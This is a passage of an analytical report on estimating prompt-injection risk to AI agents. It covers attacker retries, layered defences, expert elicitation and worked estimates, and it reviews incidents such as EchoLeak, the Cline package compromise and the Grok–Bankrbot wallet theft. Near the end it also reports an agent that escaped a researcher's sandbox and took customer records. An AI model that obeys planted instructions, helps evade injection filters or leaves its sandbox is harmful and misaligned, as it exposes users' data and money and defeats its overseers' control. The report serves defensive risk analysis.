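Many failed attacks by other people provide only limited reassurance. After 6,000 attempts to break one AI assistant failed in a public challenge, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that this guarantees nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If those attempts were a fair sample of future ones, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%, but that limit doesn't apply to a more skilled attacker, who is outside the sample.

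When an estimate multiplies the success rates of separate stages, each rate applies only to the set of attacks it was measured on. Suppose a filter misses 5% of a fixed test set and the agent completes 30% of the attacks that get through, for a combined rate of 1.5%. An attacker with access to the same filter can try different wordings until one passes, which takes about 20 tries on average. If the filter judges the same text the same way each time, the attacker can then send only that wording, which raises the filter's miss rate to 100% and the combined rate to 30%. Even if that wording is less persuasive and the agent completes only 10% of those attacks, the combined rate is still more than six times the original estimate.

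How much an attacker can raise their success rate at a stage depends on what they can observe. An attacker who owns a copy of the product can see whether the filter blocked the text or the agent ignored it, but one who emails a stranger and hears nothing back can't tell whether the email went to spam, never came up in a search, or failed to persuade the model.

An analyst can reasonably use the rate measured with fixed attacks for injections that agents encounter by chance, since most people who put injections on websites never test them. For targeted attacks, the analyst needs a rate from a test in which the attacker could adapt.

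### Moving to the weakest channel

Attackers can also change where they attack. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported a large difference in attack success between two uses of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

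If a company uses such an agent for coding 90% of the time, the average success rate for one attempt is about 1.8%. That average applies to an attacker who picks a channel at random. An attacker who knows about the difference will target the graphical interface and have a 17.8% chance of success, ten times the average.

The weakest channel differs between models. In the competition, nearly all the models that participants tested on more than one kind of task were most vulnerable when calling ordinary software tools. Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when operating a computer, at 1.1% compared with 0.6%. Fable 5.1 was also most vulnerable when operating a computer in September, with 4.1% success after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. A company that changes models may need to protect a different channel.

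Blocking one channel can increase the total risk if attackers move to another where injections succeed more often. In the earlier fault tree for an office assistant, 10,000 users suffered nine leaks a month: five through email, three through shared documents and one through web pages. Injections reached 10% of users by email and only 2% through documents, but an injection in a document was three times as likely to cause a leak. If the company blocked every email injection and the attackers didn't adapt, the four leaks through documents and web pages would remain. If the email attackers instead reached 10% of users through documents, they would cause another 15 leaks, bringing the monthly total to 19.

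That is a pessimistic case, because getting text into a company's shared documents is usually harder than sending an email. But the attackers would need to reach only a third as many people as before to cancel the whole benefit. The delivery rates in a fault tree, like the other rates, depend partly on how attackers respond to the defences.

### What limits the number of attempts

Under the formula, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% only if nothing stops them from trying again. The simplest restriction is a hard limit on attempts. If a mail system blocks a sender after ten suspicious messages, a *p* of 1% gives that sender a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. The limit is weaker if the attacker can easily get new email addresses.

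Detection works like a limit of uncertain length. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign. Then

P(success before detection) = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

With a *p* of 1% and a *d* of 5%, the attacker succeeds 17% of the time. If *d* is 0.1%, this rises to 91%. Detection has little effect if it is slower than the attack or if nobody acts on it.

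*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) studies how retries and detection interact with layered defences. If each of *n* independent defences fails with probability *p*, one attempt passes them all with probability *p*ⁿ, and at least one of *N* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ. Each new layer therefore multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs. With ten weak defences that each fail 43% of the time, an attacker who starts over on each attempt needs about 4,600 attempts on average.

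Attackers who learn need far fewer attempts. Lohn also considers an attacker who can always beat a defence again after beating it once. This attacker has to get past the layers one at a time and can expect only about 13 failures before beating all ten. The benefit of layers in the first calculation depends on the attacker forgetting everything after each failure and on the layers failing independently, which safeguards for agents often don't.

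Lohn then adds detection. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences, each of which stops 95% of attempts against it, and every attempt carries a 5% risk of detection. He puts the chance of at least one breach below 5%. That calculation assumes every attacker needs the average number of attempts, but a breach is most likely to come from attackers who get lucky and need fewer. Under the detection formula above, each attacker has a 51% chance of beating one defence unnoticed and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of beating all 15. On average, four or five of the 100,000 would get through, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%. Keeping it below 5% would take 22 defences. Lohn's broader point still holds, because a few extra layers can offset a very large increase in the number of attackers.

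### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

A rate per attempt becomes less useful when an attempt can be anything from a copied sentence to a week's work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses time instead. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help an inexperienced person cause large-scale harm over weeks or months. The attacker here is the user.

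The developer first pays a red team, people who attack the system to test it, to get answers to a set of harmful requests. A curve for each member shows how many requests they fulfilled after a given time spent evading the safeguards. Real bans would interrupt this work, so the system only tells members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. The penalty is based on a separate team's measurement of how long it takes to get a new account.

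Experts then estimate how many people a year will attempt the harm, how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work, how much damage a success would do, and how long different attackers will persist before giving up. The expected yearly harm is

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success, given how long attackers persist

The estimate treats safeguards as extra time an attacker needs. If a user needs 60 days to reach a certain chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and the red team's results imply that evading safeguards for the same requests would add 120 days, a user of the protected assistant needs 180 days. Finally, the developer subtracts the harm that would occur without the assistant, since some attackers would succeed anyway.

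Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten people a year make an attempt and anyone who completes the necessary work has a 20% chance of success. The work takes 60 days with an unprotected assistant and 180 days with safeguards. If 30% of these people would persist for 60 days, the unprotected assistant leads to 0.6 successes a year. If only 5% would persist for 180 days, the safeguards reduce this to 0.1. If the harm would happen 0.05 times a year without the assistant, the assistant with safeguards still adds 0.05 successes a year.

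The result depends directly on the 5%, which is the least certain number in that calculation. If 15% of attackers would persist for 180 days, attacks on the protected assistant would succeed 0.3 times a year instead of 0.1. Red-team tests can measure how long the work takes, but not how long a real attacker would keep going. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for this and describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, such as a fixed number of attempts a year, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values.

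One assumption is that attempts are independent. A jailbreak that works for almost any request would violate this assumption, because after one person publishes it, everyone else's evasion time drops to nearly zero. The developer in the example therefore keeps the red team working after release, lets it buy jailbreaks on black markets, and commits to fixing problems within a month. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after such a jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough, though this result also depends on the chosen inputs.

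The effort curve can be adapted to prompt injection, but the one-month grace period can't. Clymer and colleagues note that their argument is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to do serious harm, and a single successful injection can make an agent send out the contents of a mailbox within minutes. Account bans also work differently, because an attacker who plants text in an email needs an account with the AI company only to practise. A ban can slow the practice, but it doesn't remove emails already sent.

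For an agent, the red team could record how long it takes to find an injection that works in each scenario. Suppose it succeeds in 20% of scenarios within an hour, 50% within ten hours and 80% within 100 hours. If 70% of attackers give up after an hour, 25% after ten hours and 5% after 100, then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.8, or about 31%, will find a working attack. The analyst would still have to multiply this by the chance that the finished attack reaches the victim's agent and succeeds there. If somebody publishes an attack that works in 80% of the scenarios, the share of attackers who have a working one rises from about 31% to as much as 80%, because even those who would have given up after an hour can use it.

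## Estimating the stages nobody has measured

A company that wants an end-to-end rate for its own agent will usually find at least one stage that nobody has measured on that agent. It can put limits on the missing number, use a measurement from a similar system, or ask experts for an estimate. Each method requires different assumptions, and the easiest is sometimes enough.

### Bounding, borrowing and asking experts

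Suppose tests show that 2% of planted emails make an email assistant attempt something harmful, but nobody knows how often its users would approve the attempt.

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so between 0% and 2% of the emails do harm. *Bounding* the stage this way assumes only that users can't make a harmful attempt worse. If the company can tolerate 2%, it doesn't need to study its users. The lower limit is useless because a zero at any one stage makes the whole product zero. A few tests can tighten the upper limit. If none of *n* independent attacks gets through a stage, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 300 failed attacks put it below about 1%.

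*Borrowing* means using a rate from another system. In the studies of approval prompts, people let through 24.2% to 86.4% of harmful requests, which would mean that 0.5% to 1.7% of emails cause harm. This assumes that the company's users and prompts resemble those in the studies, and that the attacks that fooled this assistant are as easy to spot as the requests the researchers planted. Using the full range of published rates is safer than picking one study, but the true rate may still lie outside that range because none of the studies tested this product.

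*Elicitation* means getting numbers from experts through a fixed procedure. If people who know the assistant's prompts put the approval rate at 40% to 80%, then an estimated 0.8% to 1.6% of emails cause harm. That range is narrower than the borrowed one, but only because the experts are confident. The narrower range is an improvement if the experts know something the published studies don't cover, understood the question in the same way, and don't all err in the same direction.

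### The quantitative risk models of 2025

Researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, combined these methods in 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack by criminals and governments.

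The modellers first choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities, which they cut to nine by looking at past attacks and dropping unrealistic or near-identical combinations. In one scenario, a criminal group breaks into a small company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. The expected yearly harm from a scenario is

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

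To estimate an attack's chance of success, the modellers pick only the ATT&CK tactics it requires and give each a probability of succeeding, given that the earlier ones succeeded. They often set reconnaissance to 100%, because an attacker who fails at it never launches an attack, so the number of attempts already reflects that failure.

The modellers next set a baseline for each number, which is its value if attackers had no useful AI. They took the baselines from incident reports, police data and security companies, and had a cybersecurity expert review each scenario. To test the reviews, they gave one reviewer 12 probabilities to judge, three of which were false and came with false reasons. He objected to all three. The data are still limited because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often stay silent.

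To link the numbers to benchmarks, the modellers then show experts a hacking task and ask how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a given step if this were the hardest task the attacker's AI could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and answer again, and the modellers combine the second answers. This procedure is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate".

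For the small-company ransomware scenario, each of nine experts gave 50 such estimates, for ten numbers at each of five levels of AI ability. A single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues used human experts for only that one. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. On the scenario both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and they sometimes predicted less than a tenth of the increase in total risk that the humans did.

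### How the simulation combines the estimates

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. The modellers fit a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. For quantities they use a PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

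If an expert thinks a group makes 10 attempts a year, but that the number could be anywhere from 5 to 40, the mean is (5 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6, or about 14. In the actual models, software sets the two end points to match the expert's stated confidence. The simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats the process. The results form a range for the total.

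Drawing all the inputs from the same expert matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives two steps a 10% chance each and another gives them 50% each. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 1% and 25%, which average 13%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 9% and makes half of the results 5%, which hides some of the disagreement between the experts.

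The shape of a range can matter as much as its centre. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulation showed less risk when attackers used the best AI of the time than when they used none. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' reasoning that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

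The procedure also leaves out some of the ways the inputs depend on each other. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack that succeeds more often, but the simulation doesn't link the number of attackers to the success rate. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about averages, so they give little information about rare disasters, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends modelling separately.

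### An expert workshop in March 2025

An earlier pilot is a good test of elicitation because its paper includes every expert's answers. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) studied one step of an attack on a large American company. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating the malware it needed. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

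The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had 7.5 minutes to read the material and give a first estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and 2.5 minutes to revise. Seven of the 20 people invited took part to the end, and the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

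The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the AI models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all the Cybench tasks. The second range does not show how divided the experts were. For the hardest task, the final answers were 70%, 70% and 75% in one group and 38% and 38% in the other. No expert's answer was close to the average of 58%.

The groups disagreed about what the puzzles showed. The first group thought that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI that can solve such hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second group thought that real malware development is messier than any puzzle and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Asking more experts of the same kind would not settle this, but an experiment comparing people who write malware with and without AI might. Discussion also brought the views within each group closer together,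 and one expert wrote that it had changed which question they were trying to answer. The five answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five.

Some of the rise in the estimates may come from the study's design. The experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and several felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. They also differed on whether the AI could solve a task every time or only once, and they asked how well the company defended itself. If experts make different assumptions about such details without stating them, they are estimating different things.

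### From criminals who use AI to attacks on agents

In all these models, the attacker uses AI as a tool against somebody else's network. In an indirect prompt injection, the AI agent belongs to the victim, and the attacker may not use AI at all. The arithmetic still applies, as do the use of ranges, the simulation, and the separate estimates of attackers, attempts, success and damage. But the probabilities don't carry over, because the chance of breaking into a company's network gives no information about the chance that an agent opens a planted email. A baseline requires years of incident reports, which don't yet exist for attacks on agents.

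The link to benchmarks needs the biggest change. The risk models assume that an AI that solves harder tasks is more useful to the attacker. When the agent is the target, a more capable one can complete a longer attack but may also be better at recognising it. Experts should therefore see the results of attacks on the agent, along with the test conditions. A usable question might be: "With filters off, this agent obeyed 5 of 1,000 injections written by skilled attackers. If criminals sent 1,000 emails to its users, how many would the agent obey?" Experts can answer this more consistently than a question about how vulnerable the agent is.

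### When the product and the test disagree by a factor of seven

Multiplying stage estimates can go badly wrong even when each one looks reasonable. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated the harm that AI-assisted cyberattacks could do, so as to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies have set. For a criminal group taking over a company's network, they took the probability of each phase from the ransomware scenario described above:

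0.60 (initial access) × 0.50 (execution) × 0.70 (gaining privileges) × 0.65 (moving through the network) × 0.90 (collecting data) × 0.85 (getting it out) × 0.80 (impact) = 0.084

Anterola and colleagues also had direct evidence from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, which had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 runs, a success rate of 0.60. They describe 0.60 and 0.084 as estimates of the same quantity and call the sevenfold gap an open question. They used 0.60 for their harm estimate. With 0.084, the estimated harm from this type of attacker would have been about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

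Chance doesn't explain the gap, even with only ten runs. If the true rate were 8.4%, fewer than one in 10,000 sets of ten runs would have six or more successes. The 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 10 is 26% to 88%. But an earlier evaluation of the same model found only 3 successes in 10, and the interval for that result (7% to 65%) includes 8.4%.

The borrowed probabilities for getting data out and moving through the network explain little of the gap between the product and the measured rate. Both steps are harder in the simulated attack than in the ransomware scenario, but changing their probabilities within plausible limits moves the product only between 0.05 and 0.12. The product also includes 0.60 for initial access, which shouldn't count because the simulation starts with the attacker already inside. If the 0.80 for impact, which covers the ransom attack itself in the borrowed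 scenario, doesn't apply either, the product rises to 0.17. With the most favourable values for the other two phases it reaches 0.24, still less than half of the measured rate.

Dependence between the phases could explain much of the rest. An attacker who has broken in and gained privileges is probably more skilled than average, and so more likely to complete the next phase. If the experts gave probabilities for an average attacker, multiplying them gives too low a result. In the extreme case, where every attacker who can complete the hardest phase can also complete the others, the chance of completing all the phases equals the chance of completing the hardest one, which is 0.50 here. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglected correlation between phases.

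The phase probabilities also predate Mythos Preview and don't change with the AI model. In the same simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack in ten runs and GPT-5.5 completed it twice, so no single product of these probabilities could have matched all three models' results. The 0.60 figure may also be too high for real attacks, because the simulated network has no staff responding to the intrusion.

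This failure is a reason to run at least a small end-to-end test before relying on borrowed rates multiplied together. Suppose a company's stage estimates multiply to 8%, but 6 of 10 complete attacks succeed. Some of its estimates are then wrong or describe a different attack, and averaging the two results would hide that problem.

### A likelihood matrix for assistants in production

Many organisations rate each threat by likelihood and impact instead of estimating probabilities. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) does this for Google's Gemini assistants, using a method adapted from a car security standard. The paper demonstrates 14 attacks that start from an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. In one, a meeting invitation with instructions in its title led the assistant to open the windows in the user's home.

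Impact is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. For example, an attack scores 2.5 if it requires a laptop (3), ordinary hacking skills (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and the victim's email address (2), can happen at any time (3), and starts when the user asks a routine question (2). Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". A table then combines the two ratings, so a very likely attack with critical impact is a critical risk.

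Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high to critical. They judged that if Google added a set of defences, such as asking the user to confirm risky actions, an attacker would need a cluster of graphics processors, expert knowledge of AI, details of the defences and months of work. These requirements lower the likelihood score to 7/6 (about 1.17), which counts as "unlikely", and no threat is then rated worse than medium.

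These six scores measure how easy an attack is to launch, not how often the model obeys, a filter misses the attack, or the user approves. An injection that works once in 1,000 attempts gets the same likelihood as one that always works, if both take the same effort. The new scores are also judgements, because Nassi and colleagues didn't attack an assistant with the defences in place. Adding one point to any of the six scores would raise the likelihood from 1.17 to 1.33 and move threats with critical impact from medium to high.

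The matrix is still useful for things that a success rate leaves out. It distinguishes an attack that turns on the lights from one that films the user, and its scores for effort and knowledge help estimate how many people could attempt an attack. But "very likely" can't replace a missing stage rate, because it doesn't correspond to any percentage.

### A worked estimate for injections met by chance

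Consider a browser agent whose makers have no attack data of their own. They could start with three numbers:

20 pages per session × 8 injections per million pages × 0.6% followed = 0.96 followed injections per million sessions

The 20 pages are an assumption. The 8 per million is the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in a public web archive, and it applies only if agents open pages at random. The 0.6% comes from the same researchers' test of closed models. Using it means assuming that the agent behaves as those models did when summarising a page, and that the test's 100 injections are as persuasive as the typical one on the web. The calculation has no separate factor for entry, because the 0.6% may already include some failed deliveries.

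Most of these injections are harmless. Only about 1.6% of them, or 0.13 pages per million, contained an instruction to steal or destroy data. Counting only those lowers the estimate to 0.015 followed injections per million sessions, or about one in 65 million. This estimate still sets completion and approval at their upper limit of 1, so if the other numbers are right, the rate of actual harm would be lower.

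The table gives each estimate a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. These ranges are judgements. The one for compliance, for example, covers most of the rates that researchers have measured with unmodified injections from real pages.

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages per session | 20 | 5 to 80 | 12% |
| Injections per million pages | 8 | 0.8 to 80 | 34% |
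| Share that is malicious | 1.6% | 0.16% to 16% | 34% |
| Share that the agent follows | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.6% | 20% |

Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones would give an absurdly wide range, because the inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. A simulation takes this into account. Here each input follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale where equal steps multiply the value by equal amounts. For independent inputs with this shape, the result that a long simulation would approach can be calculated exactly. If the range of each input extends from its central value divided by *f* to its central value times *f*, the range of the product extends by a factor of

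*F* = exp(√((ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + …))

For all injections, malicious or not, the factors are 4, 10 and 6, which gives an *F* of about 25 and a range of 0.04 to 24 injections followed per million sessions. Multiplying the extremes would have given 0.004 to 230. The average of the simulated values is 6.6, almost seven times the central estimate, because the high values are much further from the centre than the low ones. A company budgeting for incidents should use the average.

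Adding the malicious share raises *F* to about 53, which gives a range of 0.0003 to 0.8 malicious injections followed per million sessions. Each input's share of the uncertainty is its (ln *f*)² divided by the sum for all four. Prevalence and the malicious share together account for two thirds, so the makers should count malicious pages in the agent's own browsing logs before testing the model again. That count would replace the first three inputs with one measured number. If it were exact, the only uncertainty left would be the factor of 6 for compliance. The count would need a lot of traffic, because at the central values the agent opens only about 2.5 malicious pages per million sessions. The makers would also have to estimate how many malicious pages their detector missed.

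This estimate holds only while most injections on the web are amateur work. If attackers switched to text as effective as AgentDojo's standard attack was against GPT-4o (a 47.7% success rate), the agent would follow 1.2 malicious injections per million sessions, about 80 times the central estimate, with no increase in the number of malicious pages.

### A worked estimate for a targeted campaign

An attacker who emails one person repeatedly presents a different problem. The numbers for this case come from three places:

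| Input | Value | Where it comes from and what it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery and filtering | 100% | An assumption: the assistant reads every new email, and no filter stops any |
| Compliance and completion | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 in the public competition, with skilled attackers and filters off |
| Approval | 86.4% | Professional testers who saw a dangerous command in a coding study |
| Attempts | 100 | An assumption: each attempt has the same, independent chance |

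One attempt succeeds with probability 0.005 × 0.864, or 0.43%. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.00432)¹⁰⁰, or about 35%.

The two borrowed rates are poorly matched. The 0.5% rate includes only harmful actions that the agent also hid, but a user who gets an approval prompt sees the action anyway. The same model's rate for all harmful actions, roughly 2%, is a better match. With that figure, one attempt succeeds 1.7% of the time and the campaign succeeds more than 80% of the time. The approval rate is also an imperfect match, because a programmer clicking through commands may be less careful than someone whose assistant asks to forward their private email.

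The 35% is too high for an attacker who doesn't learn, because some targets are easier than others. In the extreme case, where every attempt on the same person has the same outcome, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 0.43%. An attacker who improves the email after each failure could exceed 35%.

A simulation needs a range for each input, so the table below gives each one three equally likely values. A lognormal curve would be a poor choice because it could produce approval rates above 100%. An untested agent might be as vulnerable to the competition's attacks as Claude Fable 5.1 (0.07% succeed), Opus 4.5, or Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The approval rates are the lowest and highest from the studies of approval prompts, plus the rate for Hossain and colleagues' ordinary prompt. The values for delivery and filtering are guesses. Three inputs with three values each make only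 27 combinations, few enough to calculate them all instead of sampling at random.

| Input | Low value | Middle value | High value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails that reach the model past all filters | 10%: campaign succeeds 13% of the time | 50%: 33% | 100%: 41% |
| Delivered attempts in which the agent carries out the attack | 0.07%: 2% | 0.5%: 13% | 8.5%: 72% |
| Harmful actions that the user approves | 24.2%: 21% | 55.0%: 30% | 86.4%: 35% |

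Each cell shows the value of one input, followed by the campaign's average chance of success over all combinations of the other two inputs. Over all 27 combinations, the average is 29% and the median is 11%, and the results range from 0.2% to almost 100%. This range reflects how little the company knows, which the single figure of 35% did not show.

The agent's success rate matters most by far. Moving it from its lowest to its highest value raises the average from 2% to 72%, while doing the same with approval raises the average only from 21% to 35%. The company should therefore test attacks on its own agent before it studies its users, and it should let the attackers revise their emails. If 10 of 2,000 attempts succeeded, the rate would be 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 0.9%, provided that the attempts differ enough to count as independent.

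If the success rate were known to be 0.5%, the campaign's chance of success would lie between 1% and 35%. Delivery and filtering would then matter most. Varying them would move the average from 3% to 24%, while varying approval would move it from 6% to 20%. The company can easily measure how many emails reach the model by sending harmless test emails with a marker in them, but it has to send real injections to find out what its filters miss. The order of these tests depends on the ranges the analyst chose. If the company already knew that at least 80% of planted emails reach the model, delivery would hardly affect the result, and approval would be the next stage to study.

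## Checking estimates against incidents from deployed agents

A company that has estimated its risk stage by stage will want to know whether the result agrees with what has happened to its users. For that it needs an incident rate, and a usable one has four ingredients: a definition of the event, a count of events, the amount of use during which they happened, and the chance that an event gets noticed and reported. If *k* incidents reach the record over *N* sessions, and each incident has a probability *d* of getting there, then

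incident rate ≈ *k* / (*dN*)

Suppose a company knows of three incidents in 50 million sessions. The actual rate is about 0.12 per million sessions if the company learns of half of all incidents, and 1.2 per million if it learns of one in twenty. Chance adds more uncertainty, because a count of three is compatible with an expected count from 0.6 to 8.8.

Public records of agent incidents usually give a count, but almost never how much the agents were used or how likely an incident was to be detected. They also often leave unclear what counts as an incident.

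### Demonstrations, flaws, planted attacks and harm

Four kinds of event tend to appear in the same lists, although only one of them belongs in an incident rate.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports four demonstrations of attacks from about ten days in July 2026. In one, the company Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could forge a user's click and make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. Six lines of code were enough, because the Claude extension never checked whether a click was real. But the victim must already have installed a hostile extension, and the attack isn't prompt injection, because it uses a fake click instead of planted text. Demonstrations like these show that an attack can work, but their number reflects how hard researchers are looking, not how often attacks happen.

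A researcher may also find a flaw in a product and report it before anyone is known to have misused it. The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security company Aim found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the instructions, and puts private data into the address of an image. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Aim worded the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter.

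Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers, and said that no customers had been affected. Aim published the details in June 2025. EchoLeak is strong evidence that one attack could pass every stage in a product that many companies used, but a count of known incidents would not include it.

Planted attacks are real attempts, but they do harm only if an agent reads and obeys them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. Unit 42 graded the attacks it found by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see which ones succeed. A "critical" case in its data is therefore a page with instructions to do something like delete a database, whether or not any agent followed them. Unit 42 also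 noted that the attacks it knew of in practice were more limited and opportunistic than the severe ones researchers had demonstrated.

Confirming harm requires evidence that an agent acted on an attacker's instructions and that someone lost something as a result. Two cases from 2026 nearly meet this standard.

### The Cline package and the Grok wallet

Cline makes a coding agent that developers install from npm, a public library of software packages. In December 2025, it set up a Claude-based assistant to answer new issues (bug reports and requests) on GitHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), a configuration mistake gave this assistant far more permissions than it needed. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that any GitHub user could trigger the assistant by opening an issue. A carefully written issue title could make it install the attacker's software. The assistant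 also shared temporary storage with the system that publishes new versions of Cline, so an attacker could plant files there to steal the publishing credentials.

On February 17, 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed the agent OpenClaw without the user's consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that the attack had exposed user data.

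The stage rates for this attack would have been high because the assistant read every new issue, which made delivery nearly certain, and no human had to approve its commands. But the role of prompt injection is still an inference. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes with high confidence that the attacker found a researcher's public test of the flaw and copied it. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the credential, so an analyst who requires proof of every step would exclude this case.

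The number of incidents to count is also unclear, because the case involved one attack, one unauthorised release and about 4,000 downloads. The 4,000 "machines" in the headline are downloads, which can include automated systems and repeated installations. The AI Incident Database lists the case once, with five reports. It also groups later events with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first, so an attack method used against a hundred companies could appear as a single incident.

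The other case, from May 2026, involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, a bot that makes cryptocurrency transfers on command. An attacker posted a Morse code message to Grok. Grok reportedly translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, and Bankrbot treated the reply as an order. It transferred 3 billion tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet linked to Grok's account, according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). The attacker later deleted the message, so CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* relied on other people's descriptions of it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reported that, according to Bankr, about 80% of the money had come back.

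Whether this counts depends on the definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could. The monitor lists the theft as an incident because somebody lost property. But the agent was not working for a user at the time. The attacker used a direct prompt injection on Grok, and the attack then reached Bankrbot through Grok's output. A company counting how often planted emails harm its customers would learn little from including this case. The monitor's classification also comes from AI-generated text, which gives two different ranges for the loss.

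Outsiders could observe both incidents because token transfers appear on a public ledger and npm is a public software library. An automated monitor flagged the Cline package 14 minutes after its release, whereas the theft of the credential had apparently gone unnoticed for three weeks. An agent that copies one person's emails to a stranger leaves no public record, and in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, some agents hid about half of their harmful actions from the user. Public records therefore probably overrepresent thefts of cryptocurrency relative to thefts of private data.

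### When nobody attacked the agent

Searches for "AI agent breach" also find incidents in which an agent broke into a system rather than being attacked itself. WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, announced in November 2026 that an AI agent had pulled customer records from an internal sales tool. According to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), a security researcher came forward and said the agent had left its closed test environment while the researcher was testing it on hacking benchmarks. WorkOS believes that nobody intended the intrusion. The account describes misconduct by an agent and involves no planted instruction.

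People have also used the same software, ARTEX, in deliberate intrusions, including attacks on South Korean banks. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes another event that may belong in this group, in which an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data. An estimate of harm from indirect prompt injection should exclude all of these incidents, however serious, because including them would make the observed rate too high and could make a poor estimate look accurate.

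These events are still useful for showing how long an incident can take to surface:

| Case | Start | Later discovery or disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
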